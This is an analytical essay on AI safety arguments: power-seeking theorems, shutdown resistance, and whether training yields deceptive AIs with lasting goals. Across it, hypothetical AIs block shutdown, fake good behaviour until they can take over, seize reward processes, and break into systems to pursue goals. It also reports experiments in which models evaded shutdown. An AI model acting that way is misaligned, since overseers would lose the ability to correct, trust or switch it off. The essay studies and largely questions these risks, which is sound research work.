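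- A maximizer picks the outcome worth 4. This is the shutdown in 6 of the 24 orders.
- A satisficer accepts anything worth 3 or more and picks at random among the acceptable outcomes. The shutdown is acceptable in 12 orders, and the satisficer picks it half the time in those, which again comes to 6 in 24.
- A perverse planner picks the outcome worth 1. This is the shutdown in 6 orders.

All three rules choose B three times in four. Each rule depends only on the values, so when two outcomes swap values, they also swap their chances of selection. Over the 24 orders, every outcome has every value equally often, so all four have the same average chance of selection. These averages add up to 1, so each is 1/4, and B leads to three of the four outcomes.

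A planner that lets the administrator go ahead whatever the outcomes are worth chooses A in all 24 orders. A satisficer that always considers the shutdown first and accepts the first outcome worth 2 or more chooses A in 18 of the 24, because its choice depends on the order in which it considers its options as well as on their values. This order of consideration works like a crude base distribution. A satisficer that first considers what an experienced administrator would do can therefore leave the shutdown command alone most of the time, even if its goals are random.

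The example also assumes that the AI can choose among B's three outcomes. If blocking the shutdown led to one of them at random, a maximizer would compare the shutdown's value with the average of the other three. It would choose A whenever the shutdown was worth 3 or 4, which is half the time. A planner therefore has reason to keep more possibilities open only to the extent that it can steer toward the ones it values.

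### From optimal policies to retargetable ones

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general result of this kind for maximizers. The lead author is the Alex Turner who later criticized the search for highly rated plans, and Shah, who described the twitching robot, is a co-author. They model the world as a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and gets a reward for each state it visits. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state s as

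Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, and the average runs over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) means that only the future counts.

Suppose each outcome in the server example lasts forever, and its reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. Power is then the average reward of the best outcome the AI can still reach. This is 1/2 after the AI allows the shutdown and 3/4 after it blocks it.

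David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives a simplified account of the proof. Suppose the futures an agent can reach from one state include, once we relabel the states, all those it can reach from another. Then the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. To determine what holds for "most" reward functions, we take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favor each side. A similar theorem applies to actions. If two actions lead into separate regions, and one region contains a relabeled copy of the other, then entering the larger region is optimal at least as often. A permanent shutdown state leads only to itself, so it offers a single future, and most reward functions favor avoiding it.

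Real AI systems are not perfect maximizers. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a property called retargetability. A decision rule takes some setting as input, such as a list of how much each outcome is valued. The rule is retargetable from A to B if, whenever a setting makes the rule favor A, we can shuffle that setting to make the rule favor B. If every setting that favors A has n shuffled versions that favor B, and no two of these versions are the same, then at least n times as many settings favor B as favor A. In the server example, n is 3 because we can swap the shutdown's value with that of each of the other three outcomes.

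They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man can either run into a ghost and die or escape and reach a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, death is best in two of the six orders and survival in four. A rule doesn't need to use values. One of their examples takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to the ghost only if the number is 1. Another picks a final outcome at random and then finds a way to reach it. They compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random, so even this rule involves something like planning.

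The prediction can reverse depending on whether a planner chooses by outcomes or by actions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose all of them are fatal except climbing down a ladder. If a planner values the actions themselves and we don't know which it prefers, the chance that it climbs down is one in five. If it values where it ends up, it will usually climb down, because staying alive lets it reach many more outcomes. Shah's twitching robot values only an action, so the theorems give us no reason to expect it to resist being unplugged.

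Turner and Tadepalli also use the game to argue that more capable algorithms are more retargetable. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, can't explore well enough to leave the first room, so no reward will make it leave. A better algorithm might learn to explore three more rooms. If it stays in the first room because the key there earns more reward than a sword farther on, swapping the two rewards will send it after the sword. By analogy, they suggest that present systems may be safe only because they can't yet carry out the long plans that resisting people would require. They call parts of this argument speculative and note that the rewards used in training may not describe what a trained agent ends up pursuing.

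### Three strengths of claim

The theorems show that instrumental convergence doesn't require maximization. But "tends to seek power" can mean several things. Thorstad separates the two halves of Bostrom's definition and adds a stronger claim that arguments for catastrophe need:

- Power would help. Things such as resources and continued operation would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goals, for many goals and situations.
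- The planner will seek some power. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such things.
- The planner will seek enough power to disempower humanity. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such things so far that, if they succeeded, people would permanently and catastrophically lose control.

Extra machines would help the server AI with almost any job. It might rent a few. It might also take over the local power grid so that nobody could ever switch the servers off. Thorstad makes the same point about money. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

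### When more power is better

The claim that power would help is the easiest to establish. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney proves it more generally. His agents move through a decision tree where some branches depend on their choices and others on chance. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to the final outcomes.

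Tarsney assumes that agents maximize expected utility, although he doubts the argument that exploitation would force them to. To represent ignorance about their goals, he draws their utility functions at random under three conditions. The conditions are that swapping the values of outcomes doesn't change a function's probability, that every region of possible functions has positive probability, and that agents that value all outcomes equally have probability zero. He then compares pairs of positions an agent could move to.

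| What the more powerful position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and some more | More than half the time |
| Every lottery the other position offers, with room to improve on each in every direction | With probability 1 |
| The same as in the first row, but only after relabeling outcomes | At least half the time |
| The same as in the second row, but only after relabeling outcomes | More than half the time |

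Survival usually belongs in the first row, because an agent that survives can still do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed. Free information is similar, since an agent can ignore it.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow warns that results like these can become true by definition. If power means being able to achieve one's ends at no cost, it is useful, but so are free birthday candles and a free ability to dance the Macarena. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but informative, because they also imply that agents will sometimes accept costs or risks to gain power. He grants that real choices nearly always close off some possibilities, so the first two rows will rarely apply exactly.

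How much risk an agent will accept depends on what it can get without more power. Suppose a maximizer values gaining power at 1, failing in the attempt at 0, and its safe option at v. It will make the attempt only if its chance of failure is below 1 − v. That limit is 10% if v is 0.9 and 70% if v is 0.3. Power can therefore be useful to two agents even when only one of them has good reason to pursue it.

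### A bias, not a guarantee

Gallow finds much less convergence on seeking power than Bostrom did. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. He assumes that we expect her to be equally satisfied, on average, with each way the world could turn out, and that our uncertainty is symmetric around that average. He also assumes that we learn nothing about how much she likes one world from how much she likes another. Sia can care about her own actions too. If she wants to calculate digits of pi, for example, she might prefer not to take time off to disempower people.

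Under these assumptions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one act to another as the other way around. With three or more acts, however, some are more likely than others to be the best. An act with a predictable result has an expected utility that depends heavily on how she feels about one world, so it could be very high or very low. An act that might lead to many worlds averages over all of them and usually lands near the middle. If her desires follow normal distributions with the same spread, the spread in an act's expected utility is proportional to

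√(ΣP(w)²),

where P(w) is the probability that the act leads to world w. This is 1 for a certain result, about 0.71 for an even chance of two results, and 0.5 for an even chance of four. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia chooses the most predictable about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29% of the time.

Gallow finds two other biases. One is toward keeping the agent's present desires, though Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires this. The other is toward acts that leave the agent more choices later, which is the closest of his results to the power-seeking theorems. This second bias is compatible with his result about pairs of acts, because any two complete plans may be equally likely to beat each other even when most plans start the same way. In the server example, three of the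 four plans start by blocking the shutdown.

But the bias toward acts that leave more choices for later can conflict with the bias toward acts with predictable results. In a discussion of a draft, Gallow said that acts which open up more choices are favored because more plans begin with them, but disfavored because their results are less predictable. He had no idea which effect would be stronger in the case he was asked about. He also doubts that survival or greater intelligence leaves less to chance, since a smarter Sia can't yet know what she will choose, and a highly disruptive agent may make the future harder to predict by staying alive.

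He also proves that if Sia has n acts to choose from, each has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being her choice, whether or not it disempowers people. That minimum is 25% with three acts and 12.5% with four. Tarsney replies to this kind of result that power-seeking need not be guaranteed, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be "more than enough to worry about". That seems right, but the 50% figure is relevant only if such an agent's goals would be anything like a random draw, and neither Tarsney nor Gallow claims to have shown that they would be.

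Tarsney himself proves a limit on what the theorems can predict. No measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that holds for all random agents. Suppose there are four outcomes and an agent has to choose between two abilities:

- It can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely.
- It can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each.

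Suppose an agent can either rule out one of four equally likely outcomes or raise the chance of one of them to 1/2. If it values three outcomes equally and gets no utility from the fourth, it should rule out the fourth, which gives it expected utility 1 rather than 5/6. If it values only one outcome, ruling out another gives it just 1/3, so it should raise the chance of its favorite to 1/2. Both abilities are kinds of power, and which one an agent wants depends on its goals.

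The difficulty mostly disappears for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent in Tarsney's model would want this power unless it already expected a very good outcome or would have to give up a great deal to try. He therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive for an AI that could realistically take control of everything than for one with many rivals. Much of the argument then depends on the factual question of how far ahead of everyone else one AI could get.

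### Enough power to disempower humanity

As Tarsney defines power, one agent can gain it without taking it from another. If everyone in a group of friends will accept whatever pizza anyone suggests, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents that want different things and refuse to give way are more likely to come into conflict, but Tarsney leaves open when gaining power requires disempowering others. Thorstad argues that nobody has settled this question, either informally or with theorems.

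Thorstad considers the informal argument that people will build misaligned AI systems, with goals they didn't intend, and that these systems will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. He replies that some misalignment is almost certain but may be trivial, as in a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else enough to outweigh that concern.

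The usual evidence is training that went wrong. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see them. Another, meant to open chests with keys, learned to collect the keys for their own sake. Thorstad thinks these failures come from simple systems that did not understand what people wanted. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would speed up cancer research by giving everyone tumors, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

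He concludes too much from the chat with GPT-4o, which shows only that the model can recognize a monstrous plan when somebody describes one and asks about it. A system working on a long task may arrive at such a plan in small steps, and it can know what people want without choosing plans accordingly. But he is right that the examples of the tomatoes and the keys don't support a conclusion about world domination without some further argument about how such errors grow.

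Thorstad raises three objections to using the theorems as that argument. The first is that the theorems cover keeping one's options open and avoiding shutdown, while Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense. An agent might resist shutdown to keep helping people. Disempowering people might even reduce its options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

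His objection about durability is that designers could apparently solve the problem with a trick. They could replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. In the example with four outcomes, splitting the shutdown into nine harmless outcomes would give option A nine of the twelve, so the same planners that blocked the shutdown three times in four would now accept it that often.

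Thorstad has some sympathy for the reply that the nine outcomes should count as one, because no sensible agent would see much difference between counting one sheep and counting another. But accepting it means giving up the even spread, since we would have to know which differences matter to agents before we could count outcomes. The original example has the same problem, because it treats rented machines as a separate outcome and all the ways of being shut down as one.

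His last objection is that we learn little about how likely an AI is to have particular goals by counting the possible ones. Thorstad, for example, values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers gives another possible set of values, but he was never at serious risk of having it. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 creates many more ways to rearrange the numbers, most of which favor a crime, but it hardly raises the chance that he will commit one.

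This seems to refute any argument that infers how probable goals are directly from how many there are. It is less convincing as reassurance, because the person at the crossing learned decent values from a human upbringing that usually works, and the two sides disagree partly about whether AI training works as well. If training fixed an AI's values only in familiar situations, an even spread of probability might fairly describe our uncertainty about its values in unfamiliar ones.

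### What shutdown resistance requires

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) try to supply such a connection between training and goals with a theorem, which Thorstad explains and criticizes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). They assume that an AI learns a goal that leads to the best behavior in every state it visits during training, and that all such goals are equally likely. The AI then reaches a new state where it can either shut down or go on to other states it has never visited. For any goal that favors shutdown there, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state to which the AI can keep returning gives another goal that fits the training equally well. If the AI cares enough about the distant future, this new goal favors staying on. The more such states there are, the more swaps are possible, so shutdown becomes less likely.

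Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Language models also learn general features of situations, so a model that honors shutdown requests in training has some tendency to honor unfamiliar ones. He accepts that training may include too few shutdown requests and catastrophic risks, but that would be a reason to worry about particular training methods, which the theorem doesn't describe.

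He also discusses a theorem by Thornley that matters more for the restated argument, because it doesn't assume that preferences are complete. The theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, press it, or make it less likely that somebody else will. The agent has transitive preferences, prefers higher chances of better results, plans by reasoning backward from later choices, and doesn't care about interfering with the button for its own sake. If it prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on to what it expects when it is shut down, it will reliably act to prevent the button being pressed. An agent with some gaps in its preferences can therefore resist shutdown just as a maximizer would.

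Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement, but drops it when told to. A request can similarly change an AI's choice, partly by giving it information. Suppose, using invented numbers, that staying on is normally worth 10 to an AI, shutting down is worth 4, and causing a catastrophe is worth −1,000. If the AI thinks there is a 0.1% chance that staying on will cause a catastrophe, staying on is worth about 9, so it stays on. If an urgent request raises its estimate to 2%, staying on is worth about −10, so it shuts down. An AI that values catastrophe at only −10 would stay on in both cases, because staying on would still be worth 9.6 after the request.

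To predict catastrophic resistance to shutdown, we therefore also have to assume that the AI cares little about what people lose or won't believe their warnings, and that it cares little about respecting their wishes as an end in itself. Showing that survival helps with one goal isn't enough either, because an AI may have many goals and we need to know how it weighs them. Thorstad thinks recent experiments in which models evaded shutdown don't supply these premises, since the tasks were harmless and clearer instructions largely removed the behavior.

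Thorstad also criticizes a design by Cullen and colleagues that uses preference gaps to avoid the problem. Their agents have no preference between histories of different lengths. In small simulated worlds, the agents learned to choose at random among the available lengths while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. They had no reason to prolong their operation, so they are a working example of planners that don't seek this kind of power. But they give up anything they could gain by running longer. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100, an agent that chooses each length half the time gets 50.5 on average, while a maximizer gets 100. Thorstad doubts that this loss is worth accepting until somebody shows that the danger is real.

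### Which claim the restated argument needs

To predict a catastrophe, the restated argument needs the strongest claim, that a planner will seek enough power to disempower humanity. In the plan version, the claim is that a search will return plans that would disempower humanity if carried out. None of the theorems establishes either claim. They do support the claim that power would help, with or without maximization. They also support the claim that a planner will seek some power, but only if its goals are spread widely enough, it has enough control over what happens next, and the downsides are small.

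The theorems also vary the goal while holding the options fixed, whereas Bensinger holds the goal fixed and varies the plan. So even if most possible goals favor blocking a shutdown, most plans for keeping some servers online over a weekend might not block one.

Many of today's planners get their goals from their users. Such a planner is highly retargetable, because a new instruction sends it toward a different outcome, but users' requests aren't spread evenly over outcomes. If nine in ten users of the server AI want the maintenance shutdown to go ahead, an AI that does what they ask will choose A nine times in ten, however many outcomes B offers. To predict whether such a planner will seek power, we would have to look at what users ask for, or at whether it has picked up goals that nobody gave it.

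The most promising argument for the strongest claim starts from how difficult a goal is to achieve, which none of these theorems measures. If people would stop every attempt to reach some goal whenever they could, then any successful plan has to remove their ability to stop it. This is true for satisficers as well as maximizers, regardless of how common such goals are. But a planner could fail at the task, or stop and report that it found no acceptable way to do it. We would also still need a reason to think that someone will give an AI such a goal, or that it will acquire one in training.

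## Does planning for a task produce goals that outlast it?

The theorems about power-seeking take a planner's goals as given. We can't infer that an AI that plans well for one weekend would work against people for years unless we have a reason to think training would give it a lasting goal. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a skeptical post, concludes that two well-known stories about how training could end in a takeover both depend on lasting goals, and that the public arguments for expecting such goals are weak. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) makes the most careful case that they could arise.

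### A rat and a lever

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* begins with a weak sense in which a system can have goals. A laboratory rat has learned to take three steps forward and press a lever when it hears a certain note. A scientist puts the rat six steps from the lever and plays the note again. We are treating the rat as a mechanism that repeats a movement if we expect it to take three steps and paw at the air, and as an agent with a goal if we expect it to take six steps and press the lever. Treating it as an agent is justified if this predicts its behavior better.

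By the post's definition, a system has a goal if it is internally coherent and behaviorally flexible. Coherence means that its parts all push toward the same result in a given range of situations, and flexibility means that it can get around obstacles to that result. Some ants lose their coherence when a parasite infects them. They still forage for their own survival, but every night they climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may eat them and complete the parasite's life cycle. A cactus is coherent but not flexible, since it grows spines to deter herbivores even in a greenhouse where there are none.

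Developers want AI to be both coherent and flexible. It should work toward whatever the user asks for, and find another way if a tool is missing or some code doesn't run. The post therefore accepts that future AIs will have goals in this sense. But coherence is always relative to a range of situations. The server AI could pursue uptime coherently and flexibly all weekend, then dismantle the same servers just as coherently and flexibly on Monday.

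### What the takeover stories add

According to *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, the takeover stories need two further assumptions about what training produces by default, without anybody aiming for it:

- The Preference Assumption: the AI forms preferences about outcomes that stay the same in every context and reach beyond the current training episode.
- The Planning Assumption: the AI plans to bring about the outcomes that these preferences rank highest.

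Together they amount to plan search in the service of lasting goals. The post calls this combination Consequentialist Planning.

Two researchers, Gillen and Barnett, had argued that powerful AIs will behave roughly as though they were optimizing for outcomes. The post replies that their arguments support only one of these two claims:

- For every episode, there is some outcome that the AI pursues in that episode.
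- There is some outcome that the AI pursues in every episode.

A taxi driver has a destination on every trip, but it isn't always the same one. Likewise, even great skill at pursuing outcomes doesn't show that an AI pursues the same outcome in every task.

Carlsmith defines an "episode" as the period after an action over which training directly penalizes the AI for ignoring the consequences. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, an episode can't last longer than six months, because nothing that happens after July 1 can affect how the AI was trained. Episodes are usually much shorter.

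Developers can misjudge how long a training episode is. Suppose an agent can either take 1 unit of reward each day or give 10 units to the next day's agent. A developer who calls each day an episode may expect the agent not to care about tomorrow. Carlsmith reports that when Krueger and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of test, agents trained with a common method learned to take the 1 unit. But with certain settings, some agents trained with another method, Q-learning, chose to give to the next day's agent almost 90% of the time. Training can therefore encourage an AI to care about later events even when developers think they have ruled this out.

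### The deceiver and the reward maximizer

One of the two takeover stories is deceptive alignment, which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has set out in the most detail:

1. Early training gives the AI a rough set of aims and habits that tend to earn good scores.
2. The AI learns that it is an AI in training.
3. Further training turns its rough aims into consistent long-term goals.
4. The AI realizes that training would change those goals if it misbehaved, so it behaves well until it can safely stop.

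In *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, Xu compares such an AI to a student at an etiquette school who doesn't care about proper behavior but can graduate only by seeming to care. The story uses the Preference Assumption to claim that the AI acquires long-term goals, and the Planning Assumption to claim that it behaves well in order to achieve them.

The other story comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). A company called Magma trains a model called Alex on many difficult tasks, using human ratings as the reward. The raters have predictable blind spots, so a dishonest answer sometimes scores higher than an honest one. Training therefore favors working out what will score well and doing that. Alex comes to value reward itself, and once it is beyond human control, it takes over so that nobody can limit its reward.

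*Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues that this ending again requires a lasting goal, and a strange one. In a simple training method called REINFORCE, each action changes the network's weights θ, the numbers that determine its behavior, by

Δθ = α · r · ∇ log π(a|s),

where α is a step size, r is the reward, and the last factor is the direction of change that makes action a more likely in situation s. A reward of 2 pushes the weights twice as far in that direction as a reward of 1. So r controls how much training changes the network, and when training stops there is no r to maximize. To want reward after that, Alex would have to extend the idea to something that still exists, such as a number stored on a particular computer, and then want that in every context.

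The post doubts that planning for a task would produce goals that outlast it. People who lose their faith usually fall back on other habits rather than devote themselves to what God would have wanted if he had existed. Similarly, an AI might flatter its raters when it has them and otherwise behave much as it did before. That would be a real fault, but it wouldn't give the AI a reason to take over.

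Carlsmith agrees that people are too quick to assume that an AI that wants reward in this episode will want it forever. But he points out that an AI that cares only about the current episode can still be dangerous if the episode is long. In a month-long episode, the AI has a reason to help seize control of the rating process if doing so would increase its reward within the month.

### Goals in the prompt and goals in the weights

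*Two Tales of AI Takeover* tests the deceptive-alignment story by comparing two imaginary AIs that would look alike during training. One is an assistant, a more capable version of today's models, which follows instructions helpfully, honestly and without causing harm. Its aims can be ambitious, such as keeping a company profitable for years, but they come from the prompt. The other is a deceiver that has a fixed goal in its weights and uses it to decide how to respond to every prompt.

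Suppose a company asks the assistant and the deceiver on Friday to keep its servers running, and on Monday to plan how to scrap them. The assistant does both jobs because the company asked. If the deceiver wants the servers to run forever, it will gladly keep them running, but it will plan the scrapping honestly only if a bad plan would give it away.

The assistant and the deceiver both need to understand the request, form an aim that suits it, and know how their developers want them to behave. The deceiver also needs to store its lasting goal, use it to work out what to do in each task, and watch for signs that it could get away with a takeover. None of this extra work improves its scores in training. According to the post, there is therefore no obvious reason for training to produce the deceiver rather than the assistant. Anyone who expects training to produce the deceiver has to give an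 independent reason why its lasting goal would appear.

### Usefulness and simplicity

The most obvious reason to expect lasting goals is that planning is useful, so companies will pay for AIs that do it well. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* accepts this but argues that customers want an AI that pursues *their* aims, one task at a time. Gillen and Barnett suggest that an AI trained on ambitious tasks might keep some ambitious motives, since training gives developers only rough control over what an AI wants. But they also say such an AI would at first have little reason to have completely stable goals, and *Two Tales* finds no explanation of how the goals would become stable. When training covers a wide range of tasks, an unconditional preference can lower the AI's scores in a huge number of ways. For example, an AI that always wanted servers to run would do worse whenever someone asked it to turn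 one off.

The simplicity argument is meant to supply the missing explanation. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, which partly explains why they can handle examples they haven't seen. "Keep the servers running" seems simpler than "keep the servers running until Monday and then stop caring", so training may produce the unrestricted goal first. Hubinger holds that turning an AI's rough aims into long-term goals is a short and simple change, and Ngo and Xu have made similar claims about restricted goals in general.

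According to the post, this objection assumes that every goal starts out unlimited and that any limit is an addition. Baking bread, winning a chess match and scheduling appointments without conflicts each come with their own standard of success, which is enough to determine when they are over. This is convincing for jobs that finish, but less so for jobs like keeping servers online, where only the user's request determines when to stop. Carlsmith also gives the example of an AI that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem but may still care whether anyone solves it after the time is up.

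Even if restrictions do cost something, the deceiver's extra machinery has a cost too. Suppose, as in the example of plans drawn at random, that every extra bit of description halves the chance that training finds a design. Let the assistant need 20 bits to limit its aims to the task, and let the deceiver need m bits for its extra machinery. The odds of deceiver to assistant are then

2^(20 − m).

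If m is 10, the deceiver is 1,024 times as likely as the assistant, and if m is 30, the odds are reversed. Nobody has measured either quantity in a real network, so we can't tell from the argument which design to expect.

It isn't clear what "simple" should mean here either. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope consider defining it as having a short description in a language that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses. But then calling a goal simple only repeats the claim that it is likely. Ngo has suggested that simplicity could matter in another way, because minds may simplify their values into a few principles, as utilitarians do. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* replies that if an AI had learned to value deferring to people, and this didn't reduce neatly to a preference about outcomes, then simplifying its values could make deference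 the basis for all the others.

### Counting goals

Another argument for expecting a deceiver is that far more goals are misaligned than aligned. An aligned AI has to value what people value, which is quite specific, while a deceiver can want almost anything, as long as it has reason to behave well in training. So if training produces one or the other, it will probably produce a deceiver.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* replies that the number of possible lasting goals is irrelevant until we have some reason to expect a lasting goal. It cites Pope's parody about image generators. Such a generator could draw a llama in its early layers, erase it, and then draw what the user asked for. There are many networks that would do this, one for each possible llama, and only one that simply draws the requested picture, but nobody concludes that image generators secretly draw llamas.

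Belrose and Pope also test the reasoning on a case where we know the answer. Researchers trained a network to add two numbers, each from 0 to 9,999, using 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of rules that fit all the examples is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992).

Almost all of these rules get nearly every other problem wrong. If training had picked among them at random, the network would have been useless on new problems, but it learned to solve them. Training found a good network even though bad ones can be found too. When other researchers deliberately rewarded networks for failing on new examples, they got networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on the rest. The weights of these networks were often close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds.

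This supports Thorstad's objection to inferring how likely goals are from how many there are. But the comparison is weaker evidence against deceivers in particular. A network that hasn't learned to add will fail on new sums, whereas a deceiver will pass new tests as easily as an honest assistant. The addition result supports the claim that training favors general rules, but it doesn't show which motive produces good behavior when several would produce the same behavior in every test.

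A count also depends on how we describe the possibilities, as with Thorstad's Dreamland. A later post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates this with an old puzzle about an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle. If we draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If we pick the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3.
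- If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, the answer is 1/2.
- If we pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disk, the answer is 1/4.

The probability that a random chord of a circle exceeds a given length has no single correct answer until we know how the chord was chosen, and the post holds that the same is true of the probability that an AI has particular goals. One reader objected that friendly goals would make up a tiny share under almost any description, unless someone deliberately wrote the description to favor them. The post's writer replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced legs anyway. Both eventually accepted that counting possible goals provides some evidence, but that the details of training matter much more.

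Hubinger has since defended the counting argument in another form, claiming that the core logic of deception is simpler than the core logic of alignment. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* responds that this version also assumes lasting goals, or at least that they are simple.

### Is a consistent criterion already a goal?

Yudkowsky's remarks in the 2021 dialogues suggest a different reply to the imaginary assistant, which is that it must have a lasting goal even if nobody has noticed it. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* reconstructs his view in three parts:

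1. If an AI reliably gives helpful answers, some mechanism must be selecting helpful answers over unhelpful ones. That mechanism applies the same criterion in every context.
2. To do useful work, the criterion has to take account of what happens after the episode ends.
3. Effective thinking is a search for inputs whose results score highly, and a system that is coherent by its own scoring can be described, at least roughly, as having consistent utilities. Shaping what the AI cares about therefore means shaping a utility function, and even small mistakes in it could be fatal.

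The post accepts that there must be a mechanism and that the AI will often consider the distant results of its actions. But the constant criterion could be something like "do what the user asks, helpfully and without causing harm". This could give the AI the aim of getting somebody to a meeting next Thursday in one episode and of answering a scientific question in another. The criterion stays the same while the outcomes the AI aims for change, just as a taxi driver's rule of going where the passenger asks doesn't make her prefer any particular destination.

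The part about utilities brings back the assumption that the AI maximizes utility, which the restated argument was supposed to avoid. Shah's recipe can fit a utility function to any behavior after the fact, but Yudkowsky's conclusion requires the AI to be organized around one fixed function. According to the post, he gives no argument for that in his remarks.

A commenter replied that harmlessness looks like a lasting goal, because a truly harmless AI prefers that its actions do no significant harm. This preference, they said, is about outcomes, applies in every context and extends past the end of the episode. The post's writer answered that the AI might use harmlessness to filter its options without picturing a harmless world and planning to reach it. The commenter saw little difference, since an AI that never considers harmful options still prefers to avoid harm.

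They were partly arguing about words, but an AI that rejects its own harmful plans behaves differently from one that looks for harm to prevent. If the server AI only rejects harmful plans, it won't leak customers' data, but it also won't do anything about a leak at another company. If it has the goal of reducing harm in the world, it has a reason to break into the other company's systems to stop the leak, and to avoid being switched off before it can stop the next one. Only the second kind of harmlessness resembles the lasting goals in the takeover stories.

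### Would a planner protect its goals?

A temporary goal might become permanent. Suppose an AI starts with no lasting goals but picks up an aim that extends past the end of an episode. The AI will do more for that aim if it still has the aim later, so it might try to keep it. If this happens often enough, the AI could end up with a lasting goal.

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* replies much as Thorstad does about power. Protecting a goal usually helps achieve it, but may not be best given everything the AI values. Suppose the administrator tells the server AI on Saturday to forget about uptime and start copying files. Ignoring the message would help uptime. But if the AI cares about uptime only because the administrator asked for it, the new message removes its reason to care. To keep its old aim, the AI would have to give more weight to the outcome than to the instruction that made the outcome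 worth pursuing. So the argument that an AI will protect its goals works best for one that acts mainly to satisfy its preferences about outcomes. Such an AI is much closer to a maximizer than a mere plan search is, even if it doesn't maximize perfectly.

### How a lasting goal could arise anyway

Carlsmith doesn't claim that planning implies lasting goals. He describes three ways in which training could produce them:

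- The goal appears before the AI knows it is in training. An AI rewarded for collecting gold coins learns to want coins over all time, because in training this works just as well as wanting coins now.
- The goal appears after the AI knows it is in training, but for unrelated reasons. A scientific AI's aims keep shifting until it wants to understand as much about the universe as it can.
- The goal appears because it leads to scheming. An AI is curious only about the present episode, and its curiosity costs it some reward. If training stretched that curiosity over the long term, the AI would have a reason to earn full reward now in order to satisfy its curiosity later.

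Gradient descent, the standard training method, poses a difficulty for the last path because it changes a network in tiny steps, each in the direction that improves its score. Extending the time horizon of an AI's curiosity from one hour to two probably wouldn't give it a reason to scheme, so that step would bring no extra reward. Carlsmith asks whether a tiny change to the brain of a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family soon could make him devoted to the distant future. It seems not, but Carlsmith doesn't rule the path out, because people once had similar intuitions that eyes could never evolve.

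The other two paths don't require training to favor scheming. Carlsmith also gives a reason a goal might outlast the episode by accident. In training, an AI may measure time in simulated steps, words or clicks rather than hours and days. Suppose the server AI learned to care about the next 500 steps of a simulation that runs in a few minutes. If it acts once an hour in the real world, 500 steps last almost three weeks.

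An AI might also start with a mix of impulses and habits, reflect on what it "really wants", and settle on something that reaches far into the future. Some people have done this, and now try to influence what will happen trillions of years from now, though evolution has been running for only a few billion. Carlsmith warns against treating them as typical. Plenty of reflective people care mostly about the near future, and many AI safety researchers are longtermists who may be too ready to assume that any rational mind would come to agree with them.

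*Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues that training should remove lasting goals because they compete with the task. An AI given five minutes to solve a mathematics problem would get a bad score if it spent them urging people to solve it within the next century. Developers could also test for such goals, for example by offering the AI fewer coins now in exchange for more later and penalizing it for accepting. But this works only if the conflict comes up in training, and before the AI understands what the developers are doing. After that, an AI that wants coins forever might turn down the offer to keep the developers from changing its goal.

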